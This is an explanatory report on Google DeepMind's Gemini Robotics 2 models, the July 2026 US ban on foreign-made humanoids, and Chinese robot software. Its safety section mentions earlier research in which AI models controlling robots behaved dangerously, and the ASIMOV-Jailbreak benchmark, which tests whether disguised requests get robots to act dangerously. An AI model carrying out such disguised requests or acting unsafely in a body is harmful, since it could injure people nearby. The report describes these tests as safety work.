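# Gemini Robotics 2 and US–China competition over robot software and hardware

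## What did Semafor claim about robot brains and bodies?

On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of AI models for controlling robots. Its main new feature was control of a whole humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body), since the laboratory's earlier models had moved only the upper body. Two days before the release, the United States had closed its market to new models of foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds (four-legged robots). The ban mostly affects China, which makes most of the world's humanoids. On 31 July, the news outlet Semafor linked the two events in a short item, claiming that the West leads China in robot "brains" but that the US will have fewer bodies to put them in.

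The ban began on 27 July, when a group of security officials that the White House had convened from across the executive branch sent two National Security Determinations to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that must authorize most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the US. One covered robots and the other covered power inverters, which feed electricity from sources such as solar panels into the grid. The next day, in a public notice, the FCC (2026) added both kinds of equipment to its Covered List, whose entries cannot receive new authorizations, and said the law required it to do so. According to an accompanying fact sheet (FCC, 2026), shops could keep selling models the agency had already approved.

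Reactions came on 29 July. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the move protectionism that would hurt American companies and consumers, as Chan Ho-him reported for the Associated Press. Google DeepMind's announcement followed on the Thursday, in a post by Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. (The models are no longer the laboratory's newest. On 10 November it released a successor, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes as its most capable yet.)

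No public evidence suggests that Google and the government coordinated the two events. Parada does not mention the ban, and the FCC's fact sheet does not mention Google. Semafor did not suggest coordination either. It linked two pieces of news from the same week because it thought one changed the meaning of the other.

### The claims in the item

Semafor began with Google's promotional videos, in which a robot ties a trash bag and screws in a small lightbulb. It took the videos as a sign that general-purpose robots are a step closer, and wrote that such advances "point to the West's lead over China in robotics software". This implies both that the West leads and that the release is evidence of it. The second claim is harder to establish, because an impressive result shows a lead only when compared with what competitors can do, and the item names no Chinese model. A natural test would be to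 have Western and Chinese software attempt the same tasks, preferably on the same robot.

"Fewer bodies" has to mean fewer than the US would otherwise have had, because nobody is taking robots out of American laboratories and models that the FCC approved before 28 July remain on sale. The gap would grow as the approved models age and foreign makers bring out better ones. The shortfall could also include American machines. On 29 July, Semafor reported that many US robot makers rely on Chinese components or do some of their assembly overseas, which could make their new models ineligible.

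The argument depends on two factual claims. Semafor wrote that "there simply aren't that many US-made robots yet", and that many American researchers and startups train and test their technology on Chinese hardware. The ban would matter much less if either claim were false. For example, laboratories with plenty of domestic humanoids to choose from would have little need for Chinese ones. If both are true, a shortage of robot bodies is also a problem for robot software, because developers lose the machines they test it on.

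Fortune (2025) had already made the point about researchers. It reported that the most common humanoids at a humanoid robot summit in Silicon Valley came from the Chinese company Unitree, partly because American researchers buy its relatively cheap model to test their own software. The point is also consistent with Semafor's report on the day of the ban that Americans use Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds almost solely for entertainment and research. Neither outlet gave a figure for "many".

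Finally, Semafor wrote that, given China's dominance in hardware, it could take years for US robot makers to set up a supply chain without Chinese parts. It then moved to a pipeline made entirely in America, which is a more demanding goal, since a humanoid without Chinese parts could still have Japanese gears and German sensors.

Kyle Chan, the only expert Semafor quoted, was bluntest about the fully American pipeline, which he called "a hopeless cause". Chan is a sociologist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and testified in April before the congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Around that time, when a robot ban was still a proposal, he described robots and routers as the latest in a long line of American security worries about Chinese technology, according to Robotics Center (2026).

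Chan's other remarks to Semafor were predictions about the nearer future. "People are going to be pretty stuck in terms of options," he said of buyers in the US. He worried that the ban would slow American innovation and thought it could push some research to Europe, where a Chinese robot is easier to get. These predictions are easier to check than his "hopeless cause" remark because they have observable consequences, such as laboratories that cannot find a replacement for a Chinese model, delayed projects, and research groups that open in Munich or Zurich instead of Boston.

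Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser, shared this worry. He said in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports of new humanoid and mobile robots* (Demaitre, 2026) that the measure could cut startups and researchers off from cheap Chinese platforms before comparable Western ones exist. Others welcomed the ban, including Evan Beard, the chief executive of Standard Bots, which makes industrial robot arms in New York state. He told Semafor that "we need the robots to be made here", and said he had spent the night of the announcement taking calls from prospective customers. Beard had lobbied for such a measure, and his company stands to gain from it.

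### Why humanoids became an object of rivalry

Humanoid robots do little paid work so far, and the rivalry is over what they might become. Parada gives the usual argument for their shape, which is that people built the world for human movements, so a robot that can reach, bend and balance like a person could work in existing homes and factories without changes to the buildings. Such a robot could do many jobs, whereas a conventional industrial robot does one job in a place that engineers have arranged around it.

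In *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers, VerWey (2026) lists several reasons for governments to care about robots: looming labor shortages in manufacturing, logistics and healthcare, the chance to spare people dangerous work, and decades of military interest, particularly in the United States and China. VerWey also cites widely different forecasts for the humanoid market, $38 billion in 2035 from Goldman Sachs and $5 trillion by 2050 from Morgan Stanley, and treats all such figures as speculative.

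Both countries have backed the idea. In December 2025, Fortune reported a count by the consultancy McKinsey of about 50 humanoid developers worldwide that had each raised at least $100 million, including about 20 in China and 15 in North America. A McKinsey partner attributed China's lead partly to state incentives for making components and adopting robots, and to a government mandate to have a humanoid "ecosystem" by 2025. China is now far ahead in production. Analysts put its share of the world market at roughly 85%, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

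Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) presented the ban on humanoids as part of Washington's larger contest over AI. It noted that China also has more than 2 million industrial robots in its factories, five times as many as the US. Humanoids pose a security problem as well as a commercial one, because they are connected computers with cameras and microphones that can walk around a building.

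There is also a technical reason for the urgency. VerWey describes a feedback loop in which better AI models make robots more capable, which attracts investment. That investment pays for more and better hardware, which collects data that improves the models. If the loop works as its enthusiasts hope, a country cannot stay ahead in software for long while another country has nearly all the machines. It is unclear how strong the effect is in practice.

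VerWey doesn't expect much from humanoids in the near term. In the February 2026 primer, VerWey wrote that they could finish half marathons and dance at festivals but struggled to get down a street by themselves, could not handle tasks that need dexterity, and rarely beat people at warehouse work. Investors seem to have noticed these limits. Over five years, companies making warehouse robots raised about $20.5 billion and humanoid companies about $4.6 billion, according to figures VerWey cites from the data firm PitchBook.

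### How software and hardware divide the work

VerWey also divides a robot's parts into a "brain" and a "body". The brain includes the AI models, the vision and simulation software, and the chips that run them. The body includes the sensors, the batteries, the actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints) and other chips, so chips fall into both categories. Semafor used "brains" more simply, to mean the software that powers a robot.

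According to VerWey, a typical humanoid has 20 to 30 or more motors, a two-to-four-kilowatt-hour battery, a few depth cameras, force sensors at the main joints and motion sensors for balance. It costs $50,000 to $500,000. An industrial arm needs only six or seven motors and a fixed power supply.

Engineers measure this complexity in degrees of freedom, the independent ways a joint or hand can move. An elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder that swings forward, lifts sideways and rotates has three. VerWey says a humanoid's frame has about 20 to 30. According to Parada, the five-fingered hand in Google's demonstrations has 22 by itself, which helps explain why hands are such a hard part of the problem. The software has to choose a value for each degree of freedom many times a second, and a bad choice at one joint can spoil the whole movement.

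Most robots avoid that difficulty because an engineer programs a fixed sequence of movements or a person steers the robot from a distance (teleoperation). In the newer approach, a neural network chooses the movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction. It works much like the language model behind a chatbot, but it outputs motor commands instead of text.

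SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that a VLA is good at short actions but less suited to planning a long chore, so many humanoids pair it with an embodied reasoning model. This vision-language model interprets the scene, plans the steps of a task and calls a VLA to carry them out. Google describes its own embodied reasoning model as the robot's "high-level brain", a narrower use of "brain" than Semafor's.

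An example from Parada shows how the parts fit together. Someone asks Apollo 2, a humanoid from the company Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". On the design that Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe, the request would turn into movement roughly like this:

1. The embodied reasoning model receives the words and the video from the robot's cameras, locates the can, the bin and the shelf, and works out an order of steps: walk to the table, pick up the can, walk to the shelf, put the can in the bin.
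2. It passes the current step to the VLA, much as a chatbot might call a search engine.
3. The VLA combines that short instruction with the latest camera images and puts out commands for the joints, from the ankles to the fingers.
4. Small controllers in the body turn the commands into electric current for the motors, while sensors report where each joint actually is.
5. The embodied reasoning model goes on processing the video, estimates how far the step has got, and then either starts the next step or orders another attempt.

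Planning and moving are separate enough that engineers can replace one without the other. Hansen and Xu report tests of the planning model with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person who moved the robot by remote control while the AI decided what to do next. Some public demonstrations use a similar arrangement, and viewers cannot tell from footage alone whether a network or a person is choosing the movements.

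Moving software from one robot to another is harder than the words "brain" and "body" suggest. Roboticists call a particular robot body, with its own shape, joints and sensors, an embodiment. A VLA learns to produce commands for the embodiments in its training data, and commands that make one arm pour a glass of water may make a longer arm knock the glass over. Parada calls transferring skills between bodies "incredibly difficult", but reports in the same post that the smallest of the new models can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Much of Semafor's argument depends on how widely that result holds. If software transfers easily between bodies, an American laboratory that can no longer buy the newest Unitree can move its work to another robot, provided it can find and afford one. If not, the laboratory has to collect much of its training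 data again.

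## What can Gemini Robotics 2 do, and how does it work?

The July release includes three models, and none has all the abilities in the announcement. The quick adaptation to new bodies that Parada reports is an ability of Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, the smallest model, and covers only robots with two arms. Gemini Robotics 2 drives the humanoid in Google's videos. Both are VLAs. The third model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is an embodied reasoning model that plans and supervises but cannot move anything by itself.

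### The planner and the two VLAs

According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its general-purpose models, and added training data on reasoning about physical scenes. ER 2 takes in text, images, video and sound but outputs only text, so a developer has to connect it to a system that can turn text into movement. Hansen and Xu explain that the developer declares each control system as a "tool", which ER 2 calls when the plan requires it. The tool can be a VLA or other control software. In one demonstration, ER 2 used Spot, a quadruped from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a popcorn snack by calling the robot's own software for walking and moving its arm.

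According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), On-Device 2 receives an instruction, camera images and readings of the robot's posture. Google based it on Gemma, its family of smaller models, so that it can run on a computer in the robot. This suits a warehouse with patchy Wi-Fi and removes the delay of sending video to a data center and waiting for a reply. However, On-Device 2 is somewhat less capable than Gemini Robotics 2. Google lists robots with many degrees of freedom among the things it controls poorly, so Gemini Robotics 2 is better suited to a full humanoid.

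A robot that queries a large model may have to wait while the model computes. ER 2 receives video continuously and can plan the next step while the VLA carries out the current one. Hansen and Xu say this removes the "stop-and-think" pauses.

### Following the watering can

When Apollo 2 carries the watering can from the table to the bottom shelf, its legs, arms and fingers have to work together. Parada's announcement does not explain how the VLA coordinates them without the robot falling over. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning an On-Device model to specialize in humanoid tasks, describes one method, and Google may use a similar one with Apollo 2.

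In that method, the VLA sets exact target angles for the arm and hand joints, but for the legs it sets only how fast to travel and which way to face. A separate controller converts these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for each attempt. Because the controller handles balance, the VLA doesn't have to correct stumbles, which require faster corrections than a large network can usually make.

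The VLA in *CLIFT* also works in bursts. It takes two images from cameras in the robot's head, one of them wide-angle, and readings of the robot's posture, then outputs 1.6 seconds of movement at once. It plans again only after the robot finishes the burst. If the watering can started to slip early in a burst, more than a second could pass before the VLA changed the grip.

In this design, the VLA would send mostly leg orders while the robot walked to the table. Once the robot arrived, those orders would drop to zero and the VLA would mainly send targets for the arm and fingers. The leg orders in *CLIFT* have no term for height, so a robot with only those could walk up to the bottom shelf but could not be told to crouch in front of it. Gemini Robotics 2 can make a humanoid crouch, so Google has presumably given its VLA some further control over the legs.

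Meanwhile, ER 2 has to detect when each step is over. In one of Google's tests, the model sorts video frames of a task into five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing, and did better than earlier Google models and competing ones. Its errors may be harmless in the middle of a walk, but they matter at the end of a step.

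Another test covers those critical moments by requiring the model to identify the exact frame in which something happens. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the robot's hand opens a second early, the watering can may fall, whereas opening a second late only delays the release. Delays can matter in other tasks, though. Hansen and Xu give the example of pouring coffee, where a second's delay could make the cup overflow.

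Detecting failure is worth the effort because errors compound over a long task. If an errand had four steps and the VLA succeeded at each one 75% of the time, the robot would finish only 32% of the time without retries. One retry per step would raise that to 77%, provided that ER 2 noticed every failure and that a failed attempt left everything within reach. According to Parada, the system can now handle sequences that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

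### What changed since the earlier models

Google DeepMind introduced the Gemini Robotics family in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) presented a VLA built on Gemini 2.0 that could control robots directly, with an emphasis on handling objects. By that September, the laboratory had paired a VLA with an embodied reasoning model in version 1.5, fine-tuning each on different data for its role (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current release keeps this division of labor, which is over a year old.

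Version 1.5 could control the Apollo humanoid, but only its upper body and only for tabletop tasks. The July release added control of the legs and of a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, as well as cooperation between robots of different kinds. In Google's demonstration, Apollo 2 shares a job with the Franka Duo, a pair of robot arms. Hansen and Xu say that the machines communicate through a "shared semantic understanding", which seems to mean that they exchange information about objects and tasks instead of joint angles, since a humanoid's joint angles would be of little use to a pair of arms.

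Version 1.5 struggled most with unfamiliar movements. In the results accompanying Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the model scored 0.83 on situations like those in its training data, 0.81 when the scene looked different, and only 0.54 when the task required new actions. These are progress scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates Google published for version 2.

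Motion transfer also dates from version 1.5. Earlier VLAs learned mostly from data on the robot they would control, which is expensive to collect because someone has to operate that robot for many hours. Google instead trained version 1.5 on data from several kinds of robot, with a mechanism meant to give the model a common understanding of movement across them. For example, picking up a cup involves approaching it, gripping it and lifting it, however many joints the arm has. One set of weights could then control Apollo and two different two-armed robots without extra training for each, and some skills the model had learned on one robot worked on another.

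On-Device 2 applies the technique to robots that were absent from its original training. The model card reports how well that works on two new machines, the SO101 (a cheap hobbyist arm) and a robot from the company Dexmate:

| Robot | On-Device 1, least to most data | On-Device 2, least to most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

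The improvement over the first version is large, but the model still failed about a quarter of the time on the Dexmate and nearly half the time on the SO101, so a model adapted to a new robot is not necessarily ready for work. The card also gives the amount of data as average hours per task, so a laboratory with twenty tasks may need far more than a few hours of new data, although some of it would probably carry over from one task to the next.

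These results are directly relevant to whether American researchers could switch robots if their Chinese ones became unavailable. They are encouraging for researchers who use a pair of arms on a table, but they are much weaker evidence about switching from one walking humanoid to another, because Google tested On-Device 2 mainly on robots that stand in place. Google's published results for the larger model cover one humanoid, Apollo 2, with two different pairs of hands.

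### How often the robots succeed

Google published charts of success rates alongside the July release. GMagazine reports that a single version of Gemini Robotics 2 controlled all three test set-ups: Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands, Apollo 2 with Inspire hands, and the Franka Duo with a two-fingered Robotiq gripper. This is harder than using a separate model trained for each body. The figures below come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, except the insertion figure, which is from eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

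| Task | Robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-body task at a shelf | Apollo 2 | 76.3% |
| Whole-body task at a table | Apollo 2 | 68.4% |
| Whole-body task at floor level | Apollo 2 | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Tying a trash bag | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 36% |
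| Using a dustpan | Apollo 2, five-fingered hand | 32% |
| Precise insertion | Franka Duo, gripper | 89.6% |
| Picking and placing objects | Franka Duo, gripper | 74.2% |

The robot failed more often than it succeeded at each of the two tasks Semafor had picked out from the promotional videos, the trash bag and the light bulb. The videos aren't exactly misleading, but they show only that the robot can do something at least once, and a factory or household would want to know how often it fails.

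Google may have tried each task with the five-fingered hand 25 times, since all five results are multiples of 4%. If so, the 36% for the light bulb means 9 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Chance could easily explain the gap between 36% and 44%, but not the gap between 36% and 92%.

eesel AI, a software company that went through the charts on its blog, attributes the difference between the two light-bulb tasks to the movements involved. Unscrewing is forgiving, whereas screwing in requires the hand to hold the bulb in line with the socket while it turns. eesel AI also argues that more degrees of freedom made the results on fine work worse, since the gripper beat the hand almost everywhere. The charts can't quite establish that, because the gripper and the hand did different tasks. Nobody tested whether a two-fingered gripper could tie the trash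 bag, and it might have done worse than 44%. For tasks that both can do, though, a buyer would have a good reason to choose the simpler tool.

Google is fairly open about these limits. According to the chart's caption, as quoted by eesel AI, multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging". Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster, and says the laboratory is working on precision and speed to reach human-level dexterity. On-Device 2 also performs poorly on tasks unlike those in its training data.

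### Safety tests

Misunderstanding a request is more dangerous for a robot than for a chatbot because a robot can hit somebody. Parada told a reporter, in an article on Fast Feed, that safety is "even more pressing" for robots because people will put them in so many different situations. The article also mentions earlier research in which frontier AI models behaved unexpectedly and sometimes dangerously when they controlled robots.

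With the July release, Google introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. Earlier ASIMOV benchmarks tested mainly whether a model could recognize danger in text, pictures and video. The new one tests whether an embodied reasoning model can act safely as the supervisor of a VLA. It covers several abilities:

- refusing unsafe tool calls, which might include an order to swing an arm through a space where someone is standing;
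- watching the surroundings for changes;
- predicting whether the robot can physically do what the user wants;
- asking a person for help when the situation is unclear.

The last two matter because many accidents could begin when a robot tries something it can't do. For example, a humanoid might try to lift a full watering can that is too heavy for its arm when it should ask first.

Google's two release posts give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety report for details. Hansen and Xu do report that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other frontier models on two other tests, one of how well a model obeys physical safety rules and one of how well it detects people nearby. In a trial with a humanoid, ER 2 stopped the robot when a person came close and resumed work only when the area was clear.

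This is useful as an additional safeguard, but Google has warned against relying on it. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a Google DeepMind page that predates the July release, described human detection as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Industrial safety equipment normally has to meet a certified failure rate, and a neural network that interprets video has no such guarantee. The terms for ER 2 accordingly forbid its use in healthcare, transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. Read strictly, the terms would exclude many of the places where people hope to use humanoids, since a heavy two-legged machine can injure someone by falling over.

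Google tested the safety of On-Device 2 more narrowly. It examined collision rates, movement quality and behavior in unfamiliar conditions, mostly with two-armed robots that stood in place. It excluded the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control from the model's scope. Anyone who fine-tunes the model for a walking humanoid, as *CLIFT* did with an On-Device model, therefore has to redo much of the safety work. Google recommends a layered approach in which an embodied reasoning model checks the meaning of an instruction, low-level controllers prevent collisions and falls, and the hardware has its own protective mechanisms.

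### Whose robots did Google use?

The main robot in Google's demonstrations is Apollo 2, made by Apptronik, which Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* identifies as an American company. The rest of the hardware comes from several countries, but none of the humanoids are Chinese.

| Hardware | What it is | Company and its base |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 | Humanoid | Apptronik, Texas |
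| SharpaWave | Five-fingered hand, 22 degrees of freedom | Sharpa, Singapore |
| Inspire hand | Five-fingered hand | Inspire Robots, Beijing |
| Franka Duo | Pair of arms | Franka Robotics, Munich |
| Robotiq gripper | Two-fingered gripper | Robotiq, Quebec |
| Dexmate | Two-armed robot | Dexmate, California |
| SO101 | Low-cost arm | Open design from Hugging Face and The Robot Studio |
| Trossen | Two-armed platform | Trossen Robotics, Illinois |
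| Spot | Quadruped with an arm | Boston Dynamics, Massachusetts |

The location of a company's headquarters doesn't always show where its products come from. Google names most of the hardware in its posts but doesn't say where any of it was made, and an American or German robot can contain Chinese motors, magnets or batteries. The SO101 is hard to assign to any country, because anyone can download the design and print the frame at home, but the standard parts list includes motors from Feetech, a Chinese company.

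The hands are the most interesting case for Semafor's argument. Apollo 2 is an American humanoid, but Google tested it with hands from two foreign companies, one in Singapore and one in Beijing. Its most delicate tasks, tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag, depended on the SharpaWave hand. Google went abroad for the part of the body that is hardest to make, even though it has plenty of money and a close American partner. This was only one laboratory's choice, and it doesn't prove that no American hand would have worked.

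### Who can use the models

Access varies by model. Any developer can use ER 2 through the Gemini API, Google's paid interface for programmers, or through the AI Studio website. Business customers can also use it in a private preview on Google's enterprise platform. Google requires no particular hardware.

The two VLAs are much harder to get. Parada says they are available to early-access partners, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* offers everyone else a waitlist. The partners Parada thanks by name are Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, a German company that owns Franka Robotics. Google also warns prospective testers that it has not tried its models on every make of robot.

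A typical university laboratory can therefore use Google's planner today and check how well ER 2 judges progress in a video, but it has to find its own VLA, perhaps one of other developers' openly available models. It needs Google's approval to test whether Gemini Robotics 2 would work on the robot it owns.

### What version 2.5 improved

Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November, less than four months after version 2. The new version number applies to the VLA, which Parada says has better dexterity, reliability and safety in real-world environments. Google also makes stronger claims about balance. According to Google DeepMind's product page for version 2.5, the model continually adjusts the robot's center of gravity so that a humanoid can step, squat and bend as it reaches.

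The boldest claim is that version 2.5 "unlocks human-level dexterity" with 22-degree-of-freedom hands. In July, Google had described this as a goal, and a hand with 22 degrees of freedom inserted a light bulb into its socket in about a third of attempts. To support the new claim, the model would have to do the light-bulb and ziplock tasks about as reliably as people, who rarely fail at either.

The most concrete result comes from a trial with Mercedes-Benz, in which Apollo 2 picked out parts and packed them into kits for technicians. Google reported a 96% success rate, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The embodied reasoning model tracked the workflow while version 2.5 moved the arms and hands, so the success rate doesn't measure walking. Mercedes-Benz has invested in Apptronik and had tested earlier Apollo robots on logistics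 work at its Berlin factory.

The 96% isn't directly comparable with the 74.2% for picking and placing in July, because the July figure comes from the Franka Duo with a gripper, and the objects and surroundings were different too. A factory also repeats a small set of movements all day, which is easier to prepare for than a general test. Even so, 96% on useful work is a better sign than anything in the July charts, most of which came from demonstrations of household chores. Its value on a production line would depend on how the failures are handled. At that rate, a robot that packed 500 parts in a shift would fail about 20 times, which might be tolerable if the reasoning model caught the mistakes, but much less so if a technician had to.

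Google also open-sourced a new safety benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether someone can get a robot to do something dangerous by disguising the request as a routine task. EconoTimes reports that Google gave a figure of 99.5% resistance to such attempts, compared with 82% for ER 2. The 99.5% is for Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model that Google used as a simulation engine to speed up the development of version 2.5, not for version 2.5 itself. Google did not identify the 99.5% figure as a result on the new benchmark.

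## What robot software has China built?

In July 2026, the month of Google's release, two Chinese companies published large VLAs, one of which anyone can download. These models are less famous than the Chinese robots that run races, dance and do kung fu, but those performances show little about "brains" in Semafor's sense. Semafor named no Chinese model when it wrote of the West's lead, though several existed.

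### Athletic movement and handling objects

A backflip is hard on a robot's motors but requires very little understanding of its surroundings. Engineers usually train such movements by reinforcement learning in simulation, where many virtual copies of the robot can practice at once, and then copy the controller to the real machine. Unitree trains its robots this way with Isaac Lab, a framework from the American chip company Nvidia, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China.

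The method suits athletics because performance depends mostly on the robot's own properties, such as the weight of its legs and the strength of its motors, which its maker can measure. But to put away someone's groceries, a robot has to find a peach, grip it without bruising it, and open an unfamiliar fridge, and nobody can rehearse every peach and fridge in advance. In the design *CLIFT* describes, athletic training would improve the controller that keeps the robot balanced, but the VLA would still have to work out how to handle the groceries.

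A robot that excels at kickboxing can still be poor at housework. MERICS found that Chinese humanoids struggled to assemble cables and insert small parts, and that the robots in impressive videos seldom act autonomously. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as human workers.

### The main Chinese models

Four recent robot models come from a range of Chinese organizations. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a vision-language-action (VLA) model from Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes LingBot-VLA 2.0, from Robbyant, the robotics arm of the financial technology company Ant Group. AgiBot, a humanoid maker in Shanghai, followed in September with *GE-Act 2.0* (2026). *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) describes the oldest of the four, from the Beijing Academy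 of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute.

| Model | Developer | Type | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain 2.5 (January) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Embodied reasoning model | 12.4 million samples of text, images and video | Public |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (July) | Xiaomi | VLA | Over 100,000 hours from handheld grippers, then about 10,000 hours, mostly from robots | Promised in the paper |
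| LingBot-VLA 2.0 (July) | Robbyant | VLA | 50,000 hours from robots, 10,000 hours of people's hands at work | Public |
| GE-Act 2.0 (September) | AgiBot | World-action model, which predicts images before choosing movements | Up to 30,000 hours of robot demonstrations | No release mentioned in the abstract |

RoboBrain 2.5 does roughly what ER 2 does in Google's system. In one example from its developers, it is told to water a row of flowers from left to right, with the can one to five centimeters above each. The model responds with an ordered series of points, each with a position in the camera image and a depth, and other software can convert these points into a path through the room. The model also estimates how far a task has progressed.

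Because LingBot-VLA 2.0 has open weights, a university laboratory on Google's waitlist can download it today and adapt it to whatever robot it owns, including an American one. *WorldFoundry* (2026), a toolkit for running such models, lists the model as working, along with AgiBot's older GO-1 and several other Chinese VLAs. Xiaomi also open-sourced its previous model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), in February.

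Galbot has taken a narrower route, building separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work, which MERICS took as a sign of how hard it is to build a general model. In June, the startup Spirit AI announced that its model had topped a global ranking (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). MERICS had judged earlier in the year that Chinese teams still lacked foundational generalist models. That judgment may already be out of date, since the summer's releases are attempts to fill the gap.

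### How Xiaomi-Robotics-1 works

Xiaomi's team used handheld grippers to avoid the expense of operating a robot for every example. A person holds a gripper like the one at the end of a robot's arm and does ordinary work with it while cameras record how the gripper moves and what is in front of it. Xiaomi's recordings came from homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces.

The VLA needs written descriptions of the footage to learn to connect movements with language. The team cut the recordings into segments of equal length and had Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describe how the gripper and the objects changed in each. Labeling the collection took about two weeks. In the first stage of training, the VLA received an image and a description of the result, and learned to produce the movement that led from one to the other.

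The VLA contains two networks. The larger, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, processes the images and the words. The smaller takes the larger one's internal representation, adds readings of the robot's posture, and generates a short burst of movement by a method called flow matching. During training, the researchers take a recorded movement *a* and some random noise *ε*, and mix them:

x(τ) = τa + (1 − τ)ε

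At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network sees the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, *a* − *ε*. When the robot is working there is no recorded movement to aim for, so the network starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction *v*, and takes a fifth of the step:

x(τ + 0.2) = x(τ) + 0.2v

It does this five times. Suppose the right movement is 30 centimeters forward and the noise starts at −10. The direction is +40, so each step adds 8, and the value goes from −10 through −2, 6, 14 and 22 to 30. The network makes a new prediction at every step, so it can partly correct earlier errors.

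A robot can often reach an object by going either left or right around an obstacle, and the training data will contain both routes. A network that gave a single best guess would tend to average the two and drive the arm into the obstacle. Random starting points let the network settle on one route or the other.

Xiaomi's team also trains the larger network to propose its own movements, because this makes its representation more useful for control. But the team doesn't give the smaller network access to those proposals. Performance fell when it did, perhaps because the smaller network copied them and made too little use of the images.

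The second stage of training adapts the model to robots and to the way people give orders, using commands such as "put the shoes away" instead of descriptions such as "the shoe is now on the rack". This stage used about 10,000 hours of data, including more than 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots in homes and some from open Western collections such as Google's RT-1. The model expresses arm movements as changes in the gripper's position and angle, not as joint angles, so moving ten centimeters forward is the same command for a handheld gripper and for any robot arm. The robot's software can then calculate the joint movements.

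The team tested the result on four chores: storing shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. The chores were in the training data, but the rooms and the particular objects were new. Without the handheld recordings, the mid-sized model succeeded 26% of the time. Adding about 2,500 hours of recordings raised its success rate to 53%, and about 20,000 hours raised it to 75%. The largest model reached 79%. No version learned from more than 20,000 hours of recordings, so the results don't show what the full 100,000 hours would add. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added six percentage points.

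Xiaomi's model needed extra training for chores missing from its robot data. With fewer than ten hours of examples per task on average, it succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts (75%) at packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. π0.5, a 2025 model from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 16 of 40 (40%) with the same data. Xiaomi ran the test itself, and π0.5 was more than a year old.

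None of this work involved controlling a robot's legs. Xiaomi's robots were pairs of arms or arms on a moving base. LingBot-VLA 2.0 controls a mobile base, waist, head, arms and hands, but no leg joints. Neither paper demonstrates anything comparable to Google's humanoid crouching at a shelf.

### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar bodies

Robbyant's results are less encouraging, and more useful for judging how easily software moves between robots with different bodies. LingBot-VLA 2.0 was trained on data from 20 kinds of robot, including Unitree's G1 humanoid. To make the data compatible, Wu and colleagues used the same 55-number format for every robot, with fixed places for arm joints, hands, waist and other parts. They left blank the places for parts a robot lacked.

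They then trained the model on nine tabletop tasks and tested it on two Chinese robots. It succeeded 34.4% of the time on the AgileX Cobot Magic and 15.6% on the Galaxea R1 Pro. It took a keychain out of a drawer every time on the Cobot Magic but never on the R1 Pro. The training data covered 20 robot families, including both of these, but Wu and colleagues name joint layout, camera position and how commands map to each robot's body as likely reasons for the difference. An American laboratory that replaced its Unitree robot with another make could expect similar problems.

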